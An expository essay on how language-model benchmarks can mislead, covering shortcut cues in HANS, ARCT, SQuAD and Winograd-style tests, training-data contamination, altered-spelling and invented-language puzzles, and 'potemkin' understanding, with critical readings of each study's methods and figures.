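BERT did well on tests of whether verbs agree with their subjects, which require telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed its failure on HANS mostly to the training examples rather than to an inability to make that distinction. When they added 30,000 sentence pairs built like those in HANS, about 8 per cent of the size of the original training set, BERT did very well. Its ordinary benchmark score had overstated how much it used grammar, although it could learn to do better than its zero on HANS suggested.

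The extra training sometimes replaced one shortcut with another. In one experiment, the added examples included passive sentences from which the second sentence did not follow, but none from which it did. BERT then got every passive wrong when the second sentence did follow, probably because it had learned to answer "does not follow" for any passive. The large number of items in HANS is also a little misleading, because McCoy and colleagues generated them from 30 templates. A model trained on those templates can do well by learning 30 sentence patterns.

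BERT dates from 2018, and its score does not describe language models in general. Today's models write working programs from long written instructions, which seems hard to do while regularly confusing who does what to whom.

### An argument test that fell to chance

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task seemed hard to pass by a shortcut. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and the system has to choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, concluded from its first experiments that nobody could solve it just by looking at words or phrases. In a later competition, only one system scored above 60 per cent, when guessing would score 50.

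In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) reported that BERT scored 77 per cent on a test of following arguments. People without training in the task averaged 80 per cent, so BERT appeared to have almost caught up with them. Niven and Kao did not believe the result, because many items depend on facts about the world, such as what a search engine is, and nobody had given BERT those facts for this task. The 77 per cent was also the best of 20 training runs, which had a median of 71 per cent, and people who had been trained in the task scored 91 per cent.

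Niven and Kao gave BERT the two assumptions without the claim or the reason, which leaves no argument to complete. Its best score was 71 per cent. With the reason added it was 75, and with the claim added instead it was 73. They added these gains to the 71 and concluded that cues accounted for all of BERT's 77 per cent score. The sum doesn't prove this, because the gains are differences between the best runs of separately trained models.

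Their second experiment is far more convincing. They made a reversed copy of each item by negating the claim, which made the other assumption correct. Both versions in the example below give the same reason, that nobody is forced to use Google.

| | Original item | Reversed item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Right assumption | Rival search engines do not send users on to Google | Rival search engines all send users on to Google |
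| Wrong assumption | Rival search engines all send users on to Google | Rival search engines do not send users on to Google |

Every assumption is now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone can't reveal the answer. Someone who follows the argument should find the reversed item about as easy as the original. BERT averaged 50 per cent on the balanced test, and its best run reached 53 per cent.

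Niven and Kao found that BERT relied on the word "not" less than simpler models did and had learned when to ignore it in favour of other cues, although people often retell this result as the story of a model that looked for that word. Across the whole dataset, when only one assumption contained "not", it was the right one 61 per cent of the time, but in the test items the figure was 52 per cent, barely better than chance. When Niven and Kao also included reversed items in the training data, BERT scored above chance again, which they attribute to patterns linking the wording of the claim to that of the assumption. A more capable model can find subtler shortcuts, so a check that was good enough for an older model may miss them.

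Niven and Kao wrote that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That fairly describes BERT's performance on the balanced test after training on 1,210 examples. It is not a finding about later models, which were trained on far more text and can discuss an unfamiliar argument without any training on the task.

### Reading comprehension and the extra sentence

In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft reported systems that scored slightly above people on just one of the two measures used in the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), the share of answers that matched exactly. But news reports said that machines could now read as well as people or better.

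SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the answer is always a phrase in the paragraph. If a question asks for a city, a system can look for a city name near words from the question. This often works because most paragraphs contain only one phrase that fits.

Six months before the announcements, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) described a test of whether systems did more than that. Jia and Liang ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled an answer to the question but did not answer it. A program wrote these sentences by altering the names and other key words in the question and combining the result with a false answer of the right type to form a statement. Online workers then corrected the grammar. For the question of which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, the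 added sentence was "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution".

Another paragraph was about the Super Bowl, and the question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. One system correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

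Across sixteen published systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. This drop somewhat overstates the gap between the systems and people, because Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences on each system and kept whichever lowered its score the most. When they added one sentence chosen at random, the systems averaged about 47, while people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. Adding ten words of gibberish, chosen by trial and error against each system, cut the average of four systems to about 7.

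The systems had failed to distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that only shares words with it. Making that distinction is a large part of what most people mean by reading. Jia and Liang did not test the systems of January 2018, so their experiment cannot show that those systems had the same weakness, but it gave reporters a reason to ask whether they had it before comparing them with human readers.

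SQuAD's designers later added questions that the paragraph does not answer, as *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes. A system could then no longer assume that the best-looking phrase was right, an assumption that had helped make matching so effective. Current models can answer questions about whole documents in their own words, and SQuAD scores from before or after the change are a poor guide to how well they do this.

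### The Winograd schema challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, tried to rule out shortcuts in advance. In 2010 he proposed a replacement for the Turing test that would be easy to score and hard to game. He took the idea from a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis. One of them is:

"The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence."

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. Readers work this out without noticing, apparently because they know why a council might refuse a permit. The two sentences form a minimal pair, two items that differ only in the feature being tested. In Levesque's best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it" is too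 large in one sentence and too small in the other.

The challenge used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right for one sentence of every pair and wrong for the other, so its expected score is 50 per cent. The same is true of any rule that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences. Levesque also excluded pairs in which that word is obviously associated with one of the nouns. For example, a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" is unsuitable, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

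In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe what happened next. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped develop the challenge, and Davis wrote most of the sentences. They had believed that a system would need common sense to solve such problems. But Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would find a way to solve this one type of problem without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably do it.

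At the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58 per cent on a preliminary round of similar pronoun problems. In May 2019 a group led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November another group had reached 90.1 per cent, close to the 92 per cent that people scored in one study.

Some of the sentences contained shortcuts. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A system could choose the roof just because people repair roofs far more often than trees. Critics found 37 such sentences. But a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57 per cent, so word associations of this kind cannot explain a score of 90 per cent.

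In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for other explanations. They gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowered RoBERTa's score from 89.7 to 79.4 per cent. A drop of about this size is expected, since a model with 89.7 per cent accuracy whose mistakes fell at random would get both sentences right about 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would succeed on 25 per cent of pairs, and a rule that ignored the word that differs between the two sentences would succeed on none.

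Elazar and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on only the part of each sentence with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". It still got 64.9 per cent of these fragments right, so they contained clues. Once the researchers left out the sentences with obvious associations and scored the rest in pairs, it got 25 per cent right, the same as guessing. On complete sentences from the same set, it got 79.1 per cent of pairs right. These results count against a simple shortcut as the main explanation of RoBERTa's success.

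RoBERTa had extra training on some 40,000 similar problems. Without it, the models that Elazar and colleagues tested did no better than chance at a version in which they had to supply the missing word. Elazar and colleagues' better argument is that no training set of this size can cover the vast number of everyday facts that common sense requires, so it should teach only the format of the task. If they are right, a high score after this training is weak evidence of what a model knows in general. Kocijan and colleagues point out that this analysis does not cover models without the extra training. GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent without it, although some of the problems were in its training text.

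### Filtering out the cues

The practice problems came from WinoGrande, which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced as a larger and harder version of the challenge. Online workers wrote tens of thousands of problems, and other workers checked that people could solve them and that word association alone was not enough.

The researchers then searched for cues that nobody had noticed. They used RoBERTa to turn each problem into a list of numbers, and trained 64 very simple classifiers on random portions of the data. If at least three quarters of the classifiers' predictions for a problem were correct, the problem became a candidate for removal. They repeated the process until few such problems were left, and kept about 12,000 of the 47,000 problems.

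RoBERTa scored 79.1 per cent on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0. When RoBERTa was given only the words around the gap, it scored 50.0 per cent, so the filter had removed the clues in those words.

The filtering by Sakaguchi and colleagues sometimes removed more than shortcuts. In one discarded pair of sentences, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. They regard this as a flaw because a system can match the positive word with the thing the monkey likes. But people also know that animals play with what excites them, and Levesque's challenge was supposed to test this kind of knowledge. Gururangan and colleagues had the same difficulty with SNLI, since dogs really are animals and a model that never learns this from the easy examples will be worse at inference. A cue is clearly a shortcut if it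 depends on how the workers wrote, as "cat" does in SNLI, but it is much harder to classify if it also reflects a fact about the world.

The filter also broke up many pairs by discarding one sentence and keeping the other. Kocijan and colleagues counted 56 per cent of the remaining problems without a partner, and these lost the protection that Levesque had designed. Some were also badly written. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables, or the tablecloths, "were square", so the answer is already in the sentence.

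Models soon did well on WinoGrande, and by 2021 a system called UNICORN had scored about 91 per cent. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5 per cent for GPT-4, which was given only a few examples, and between 80 and 84 per cent for the best versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2. All of these models are now out of date.

Kocijan and colleagues say that UNICORN succeeded despite little progress in commonsense reasoning. This argument is risky on its own, because anyone who is sure that a system lacks an ability can treat every success as a fault in the test. But they also point out that systems of the time often gave nonsensical answers elsewhere, and that models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for it. They add that the test sentences cover only a small part of common sense, with almost nothing on knitting or farming, and that a system may resolve pronouns by a different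 method from ours. These are good reasons not to infer general common sense from the score, whether or not the sentences contain shortcuts.

In 2022 they suggested that harder tests might have a system read a long document and answer freely, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Chatbots now do both every day, so their verdict on 2022 systems should not be applied to current ones. What a pronoun test measures is still unclear. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) finds that newer language models do well on the standard tests but often fail when the context changes slightly.

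### Shortcuts in tests of agents

Newer tests have shortcuts too. In some benchmarks, a model is given the record of a failed attempt by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, and has to identify the step where the agent went wrong. Developers would like to use models for this because the records are long and tedious to read.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined how well the decisive step in a failed attempt can be identified without reading the record. On one set of 34 failed airline tasks, a rule based only on a step's position could identify the official answer in up to 88 per cent of cases. Such rules work because many failures have no single decisive step. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, rerunning the attempt confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1 per cent of failures. For the rest, the official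 answer is set by convention, and where such cases dominate, it is almost always the point at which the agent gave up. When the researchers scored only the confirmed cases, the advantage of the positional rules nearly disappeared.

A model that scores 88 per cent on such a set may have read the record carefully or may have just picked the last step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) separates these explanations by moving one cue in the record and leaving the error where it was. If the model then names a different step, moving the cue must have caused the change.

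## Remembered material and tests in invented languages

A system can also do well on a test because the test items, or close copies of them, were in its training data. This is called contamination. Unlike a dataset with a shortcut, a contaminated test may have nothing wrong with its questions. A high score is still poor evidence of understanding, just as full marks are poor evidence of what a student knows if she saw the exam paper in advance.

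### How test questions get into training data

This can happen without anyone cheating. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, web pages quote test questions, public datasets sometimes include the part meant for testing, and developers' artificial training examples may be based on benchmark problems. The K2 developers searched their training data for text that overlapped with benchmarks and removed the matches, but they acknowledge that this search misses paraphrased or translated questions.

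An exact search can miss text that has even small changes. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that tolerates substituted, added and missing words, and lists 36 suspected cases of contamination that only the tolerant search flagged. In one, about direct and alternating current, the differences included a missing "in".

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded test questions, which an exact search can miss, matched GPT-4, then a leading model, on three widely used benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. The paper also gives an example of the opposite mistake, in which an exact search treats two different multiple-choice questions as copies because their answer options follow the same pattern.

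Developers of Nvidia's Nemotron models searched the training data for both copies and paraphrases of test questions, and had a language model judge each candidate. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that they removed about 0.09 per cent of the later-stage training examples, which matched 6 per cent of the questions in the 30 benchmarks they checked. A tiny share of the training data can therefore cover a much larger share of a test. The same could be true of *K2-Horizon*, which calls contamination rare because it affected at most 0.026 per cent of the documents in any dataset.

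Even so, 6 per cent is too little to explain a large difference in scores. If a model would have got 80 per cent of the questions right anyway, memorising 6 per cent of them adds about 1.2 points, because it would have answered most of those correctly without memorising them. The effect is larger if the leaked questions are concentrated in one benchmark, or if the search missed many of them.

No search of the training data finds every test question the model has seen, so researchers also use scores to estimate how much memorisation helped. They give the model a new test of equal difficulty and subtract the new score from the old one. The new test can use fresh questions, or old ones altered so that the memorised answers are wrong.

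### Recalling, filling in a template and solving

A farmer sells 12 boxes of eggs at £3 each and spends £10 on feed. A model asked how much he has left may recall that the answer is £26. It may instead recognise a familiar kind of exercise, multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third, or it may work out what happens to the farmer's money.

If the farmer sells 15 boxes instead, a model that recalls the old answer is wrong, but one that fills in the template correctly still gets the right answer, £35. To detect a model that relies on the template, the tester has to change the steps, for example by having the farmer drop two of the 15 boxes before selling the rest, which makes the answer £29. A pupil may also use a template she learned at school, and we would still say that she solved the problem if she could tell when the template applied.

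In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made such changes to GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school mathematics problems. They turned 100 problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, and tested 25 models. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the scores on the altered ones, as one would expect if the training data had included some of the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. When the researchers added a remark that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, scores fell by up to 65 per cent. They suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

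The useless remark is the best evidence for this, because it disturbs the template but leaves the solution unchanged. The variation between versions is weaker evidence. The best and worst scores of one model, Gemma2-9B, were more than 12 points apart, which Mirzadeh and colleagues regarded as a sign of fragile reasoning. But if a pupil with an 80 per cent chance of getting any question right took 50 tests of 100 questions, her best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart by luck alone.

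GPT-4o's scores hardly fell when the names and numbers changed, so even in 2024 memorised numbers did not explain every good score. Newer models also do well on much harder mathematics. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, scored 81.4 per cent on a 2024 competition exam. That exam had been public for about a year by then, so its questions may have contaminated the training data.

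*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) gives a better indication of what newer models can do without familiar material. Models read the formal rules of a game and had to work out its state several steps later. The researchers replaced the names in the rules of 35 games with placeholders, random strings or unrelated dictionary words. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the models did not depend on having read about the games.

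Replacing the original names with dictionary words hurt the models' performance most, and replacing them with random strings hurt it least. Both hide what the original names meant, so the loss of familiar clues can't explain the difference. The dictionary words probably misled the models, much as chess rules that called the king "teapot" would confuse a person. An altered question can therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

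Some alterations also add work for the solver. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026), models scored on average 41 to 49 per cent lower on reworded logic questions. One alteration replaced the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, so the solver had to decode the planet names before looking for a pattern. Two computer science students checked that the altered questions were logically equivalent to the originals, but logically equivalent questions can differ in difficulty.

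### Linguistics puzzles in altered spelling

Linguistics olympiads are competitions in which school students solve puzzles in languages they don't know. In a "Rosetta Stone" puzzle, the solver sees sentences with their translations and has to translate new ones. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) points out that solvers can infer every rule from these examples without outside knowledge. Researchers can therefore delete an example and record which questions depended on it. If a model still answers one of those questions correctly, it must have guessed or used something it already knew.

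A model may have been trained on a grammar of a language that is new to students. This can happen even with invented languages. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) lists Esperanto among the constructed languages in the United Kingdom's olympiad, and there is plenty of Esperanto online. To deal with this problem, the benchmark *LINGOLY* uses more than 90 languages, most of them little documented, and compares each model's scores on the questions with and without the examples.

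Its successor, LINGOLY-TOO, first released in 2025, also changes the spelling. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, had experts design consistent substitutions of letters that preserve the reasoning needed to solve each puzzle. The benchmark has 1,203 questions with 6,995 parts. A small example with Turkish words shows the idea:

| Meaning | Turkish | Altered spelling |
|---|---|---|
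| house | ev | os |
| houses | evler | osmop |
| cat | kedi | tona |
| cats | kediler | tonamop |

A reader can find the plural ending in either spelling by comparing the words. A reader who knows Turkish can answer from memory in the middle column but, like everyone else, has to compare the words in the right-hand column.

Models did markedly worse on the altered puzzles, which *LINGOLY-TOO* takes as evidence that they had used shortcuts on the originals. The gap tended to be larger for languages with more written material. This supports the explanation, because models have more knowledge of those languages that the altered spelling can keep them from using, whereas a general difficulty with odd spelling should affect all languages about equally. But some models did better on the altered version of some puzzles, and a few alterations affected several models in much the same way, so part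 of the gap on any one puzzle may depend on the particular spelling.

A model may score lower on the altered puzzles simply because they are harder. Testers can check this by comparing the model with people who know none of the languages, since the original words are as strange to them as the altered ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's score falls from 60 to 45 per cent and these people's scores fall from 50 to 46. The new spelling lowered people's scores by 4 points, so a rough estimate is that the model lost the other 11 of its 15 points because it could no longer use what it had learned.

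Changing a puzzle need not make it harder for people. In *From Rosetta to Match-Up*, human solvers did no worse when the researchers converted Rosetta Stone puzzles into ones that required matching sentences with their translations. That experiment changed the format rather than the spelling, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the gap in LINGOLY-TOO is due to added difficulty.

Interpreting a low mark also requires human scores. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) compares competitors with two models that are now out of date, on unaltered puzzles about writing systems. At intermediate level, OpenAI's o1 had a low score of 42.3 per cent, but this was close to the competitors' average of 45.8. In the second round of the competition, o1 scored only 24.5 per cent, while competitors averaged 45.2.

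Yet comparing models with people can't remove every difference in difficulty. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and unusual strings break into more and smaller tokens than ordinary words do. New spelling may therefore be harder for a model in a way it isn't for a person, even if the model had no prior knowledge of the language.

### Five models and three kinds of invented language

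A language invented for the test has no original version for a model to remember. Zimmerman and colleagues used such languages to test a strong form of the "stochastic parrot" view, which is that superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, are enough to explain what models write. They described a language to a model in English, gave no sample answer, and asked for text that followed the description. The right answers were unlike ordinary text, so a model that only continued familiar patterns would usually get them wrong.

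They tested GPT-4o (though their table of model details lists the older GPT-4), OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3. The Llama-3 model had not been trained to follow instructions. They ran Qwen3 with and without its "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each of the five set-ups attempted each task 50 times. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

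In one family of tasks, the researchers gave the models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as QX and ZJ, and asked for a story in a language made of them. In a control condition, they gave the same list but asked for a story in English. Rare pairs made up a median of 57 per cent of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's stories in the new language and 0.2 per cent in the control condition, so the model was not just repeating whatever was in the prompt. Llama-3 hardly used the pairs in either condition. GPT-4o's result is a modest achievement, though, because the score counts letter pairs and doesn't check whether they tell a story.

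Another family required a second, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with the ending *-qw*. Only one of the two versions of the instructions stressed that the verbs should be unrelated. The researchers measured how similar the two verbs were in meaning (near 1 for very similar, near 0 for unrelated), and similarity fell sharply with that version in all five set-ups. The models often made other mistakes. For example, GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", where "sleep" is suitably irrelevant but the ending is on "loved".

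The last family consisted of two kinds of translation with a fixed answer, one with answers in letters and the other with answers in digits and punctuation. The table gives median scores. The translation scores measure how much the output overlaps with the correct answer, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a full match.

| Model | Similarity of verbs, "irrelevant" | Similarity of verbs, "unrelated" | Translation into letters | Translation into digits |
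|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

### One of the puzzles worked through

The translation into letters is short enough to do by hand. The task is to translate these two sentences from language A into language B:

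Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw. Marypq-gvijw qtoqw.

They mean "Mary spoke to her mother. Her mother smiled." The two languages share the same verb stems but have different grammar.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | subject, object, verb | subject, verb, object |
| Past ending | -qw | -jx |
| Present ending | -jx | -kz |
| Future ending | -kz | -qw |

Language B also has the pronouns *vf* (he), *px* (she) and *zd* (they), and it expresses family relationships as relationships in time. "John's grandfather" is *vfmqimqiJohn*, literally "he before before John".

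The verbs are in the past, so *gjyqazkqw* becomes *gjyqazkjx* and *qtoqw* becomes *qtojx*. Leaving the endings alone would move the whole scene into the future. The instructions don't give a word for "mother" in language B, but a grandfather is two generations back and has *mqi* twice, so a mother should have it once, after the word for "she". That makes Mary's mother *pxmqiMary*. Finally, the verb moves in front of the object:

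Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx.

Qwen3 sometimes produced exactly this answer in thinking mode. In about a dozen other attempts, it got the tense, the word order and the mother right but dropped the *k* from the first verb. Exact-match scoring counts these answers as failures, although the model handled nearly everything the puzzle was meant to test.

The overlap scores have the opposite fault. Zimmerman and colleagues compared them with the scores of random strings, which were close to zero, and all five set-ups scored higher. But the original sentences already share "Mary" and the stems of both verbs with the correct answer, so a model can beat a random string by copying the question, as Llama-3 did in several attempts. A fairer baseline would be the score of the untranslated sentences.

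Copying doesn't help with the translation into digits, because the prompt spells out its numbers as words and the answer uses none of the prompt's symbols. "Her", for example, becomes 354, in which 3 stands for a pronoun, 5 for female and 4 for possession. Qwen3 in thinking mode sometimes got all 26 characters of the answer right, which can't be explained by luck.

### What the researchers concluded

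Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions based on meaning, but that high benchmark scores can mislead. Both can be true because some clear successes are enough to show that a model can follow the meaning of an unfamiliar instruction, whereas a high score on a benchmark named after reasoning or language understanding suggests an ability that the model can use much more widely.

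The exact translations are strong evidence for the first conclusion. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in texts about embroidery files and email links. The training data of GPT-4o and Qwen3 is not public, so they could not search it and can't rule out that Qwen3 had seen the answers. But this is unlikely, because the researchers invented the languages, and a model could recall these particular answers only if it had seen them. The result counts against the strong parrot view, but it doesn't show that models understand as people do, and the researchers don't claim it does.

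Zimmerman and colleagues support the second conclusion by pointing to the contrast with ordinary benchmarks. OLMo-2 had scored 87.6 per cent on GSM8K and 85.6 per cent on a test of following instructions, yet its median score on the translation into digits was zero. They reject the explanation that their tasks and the benchmarks measure different abilities, because they think much of what people call reasoning requires abstraction over meaning. They find it more plausible that some benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that these benchmarks don't measure the ability they are supposed to.

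This argument is weaker, because the study has no human scores. The puzzle with digits has about 17 rules, and people who do well on school mathematics might also fail it. The required answer also breaks into about three times as many tokens per character as ordinary English. The same Qwen3 network scored 0.65 with thinking and 0.05 without it, so a score near zero doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge to solve the puzzle. The results do show that a model with a high score on a test of following instructions may not follow very unusual ones.

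An invented language also stops being new once people use it in tests. During early trials, ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of one rule weeks later. The rules and answers are now in a public paper, so anyone repeating the experiment with a later model should invent another language.

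## Why passing a human exam shows less about a model than about a person

Even without shortcuts or leaked questions, an exam can still be better evidence about a person than about a model. A driving theory test has a few dozen questions, far fewer than the situations a driver will meet. Examiners accept a pass because people who answer these questions correctly rarely have bizarre beliefs about the other situations, such as that red lights apply only to lorries. Examiners can't assume this about a model, which learned differently and may misunderstand things in ways no person would.

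Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) made this argument precise in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* and tried to measure how often models misuse concepts they can define.

### Keystones and potemkins

Their framework starts with a concept, such as the haiku, and all the strings of text relevant to it, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation, f, is a function that labels each string 1 for a valid use of the concept or 0 for an invalid one. Only one interpretation, f∗, is correct. H is the set of interpretations that people actually have. It contains f∗ and all the human misunderstandings of the concept, which are few and regular. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

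A keystone set is a minimal set of strings of which anyone with a human misunderstanding would misclassify at least one. Suppose people misunderstood haikus in only two ways, and an examiner could ask whether each of three poems is a haiku.

| Interpretation | Poem with 5-7-5 syllables | Poem with 5-8-5 syllables | Poem with 3-4-3 syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f∗) | yes | no | no |
| Human error: the pattern is 5-8-5 | no | yes | no |
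| Human error: any three lines will do | yes | yes | yes |
| A model's error | yes | no | yes |

The question about the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because a person with either of the human misunderstandings would get it wrong. The model in the last row answers it correctly but wrongly accepts the 3-4-3 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this kind of mistake a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every string in a keystone set right but its interpretation differs from f∗.

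An exam made of keystones works for people because it catches the misunderstandings people have. Mancoridis and colleagues show that it also works for models if the models' interpretations match those in H. This condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam that also asked about the 3-4-3 poem would have caught the model in the table, even though no person in the example makes that combination of mistakes. But to add that question, the examiner would have had to know that models make those mistakes together.

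A high score on a random sample of exam questions still predicts the model's score on similar questions. The further assumption is needed only to predict how the model will use the concept elsewhere. The earlier work on the human generalization function found that people readily make such predictions.

### A rhyme that does not rhyme

Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line ABAB poem whose third line was missing its last word. The first line ended in "out", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". "About" would have worked, but GPT-4o filled in "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

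Here the definition is the keystone and the completed line is the potemkin. The researchers call this combination of answers "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". That seems too strong, because a student in a hurry might write "soft" because it sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", and would admit the mistake when asked.

Another of their examples is harder to explain as haste. GPT-4o correctly defined a haiku, then had to fill in the blank before "man" in the first line of one, which needs five syllables. It chose "Old", which gives the line only two, when "Melancholy" would have given it five.

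### The benchmark

To find out how common such failures were, the researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it). They asked seven models to define each concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct.

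Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept. In classification, the model had to decide whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it had to write an instance that met certain conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, it had to change or complete an example so that the example became an instance or stopped being one.

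The potemkin rate was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The version in the conference proceedings gives 0.44 for classification, but the seven models' rates listed above it average 0.55.) The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guesses gets half of the yes/no classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task so that a rate of 1 would match guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5 per cent of the classification answers were wrong, while 0.40 on the other two tasks means that 40 per cent were wrong.

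*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical LessWrong post, suggests that the doubling was meant to make the numbers bigger. But there is a reasonable argument for doubling. A model that knew some of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest would get half of its guesses right, so an error rate of 27.5 per cent would mean that it was guessing on 55 per cent of the questions. The post also halves the rates for generation and editing, which the researchers had not doubled, and so understates the models' errors on those tasks.

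The rates behind these averages differ widely between subjects. The next table gives the percentage of wrong answers after a correct definition, with the doubling removed. Each subject's figure is the simple average of the seven models' rates.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |
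| Overall, as published | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

The subjects with the most errors differ across the three tasks. Psychological biases have the most errors in classification and the fewest in generation. Claude 3.5 wrote acceptable examples for all 11 biases but misclassified about 31 per cent of the cases it was shown. Something about the individual tasks must explain part of the results, because if failures in use came from a general gap between defining a concept and grasping it, one might expect the subjects to fall in roughly the same order on every task.

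### When a model marks its own work

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent wrong idea of it or several conflicting ideas. To tell which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce true and false instances of each concept. In separate queries, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each one was an instance. They again doubled the rate of disagreement, so 0 means a model's answers were always consistent and 1 means they were no more consistent than chance.

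The average incoherence score was 0.22, which means disagreement in 11 per cent of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.03. The researchers conclude that the models' failures reflect incoherence as well as wrong ideas. This fits GPT-4o well but not DeepSeek-R1, which scored only 0.04 and still got 52 per cent of the edits wrong, so most of its failures probably had another cause.

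The researchers also developed an automated procedure that needs no human labels for the questions it generates. A model first answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects. If its answer is correct, the model writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. It then marks all of these answers, and the researchers count a potemkin each time it rejects an original answer or accepts an altered one.

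In their illustration, a model correctly answers that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then writes a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather, and answers that the two people are third cousins. This answer is right, because two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers share great-great-grandparents, but the model marks it wrong. The researchers count this marking mistake too, since a marker who understood cousins would have accepted the answer.

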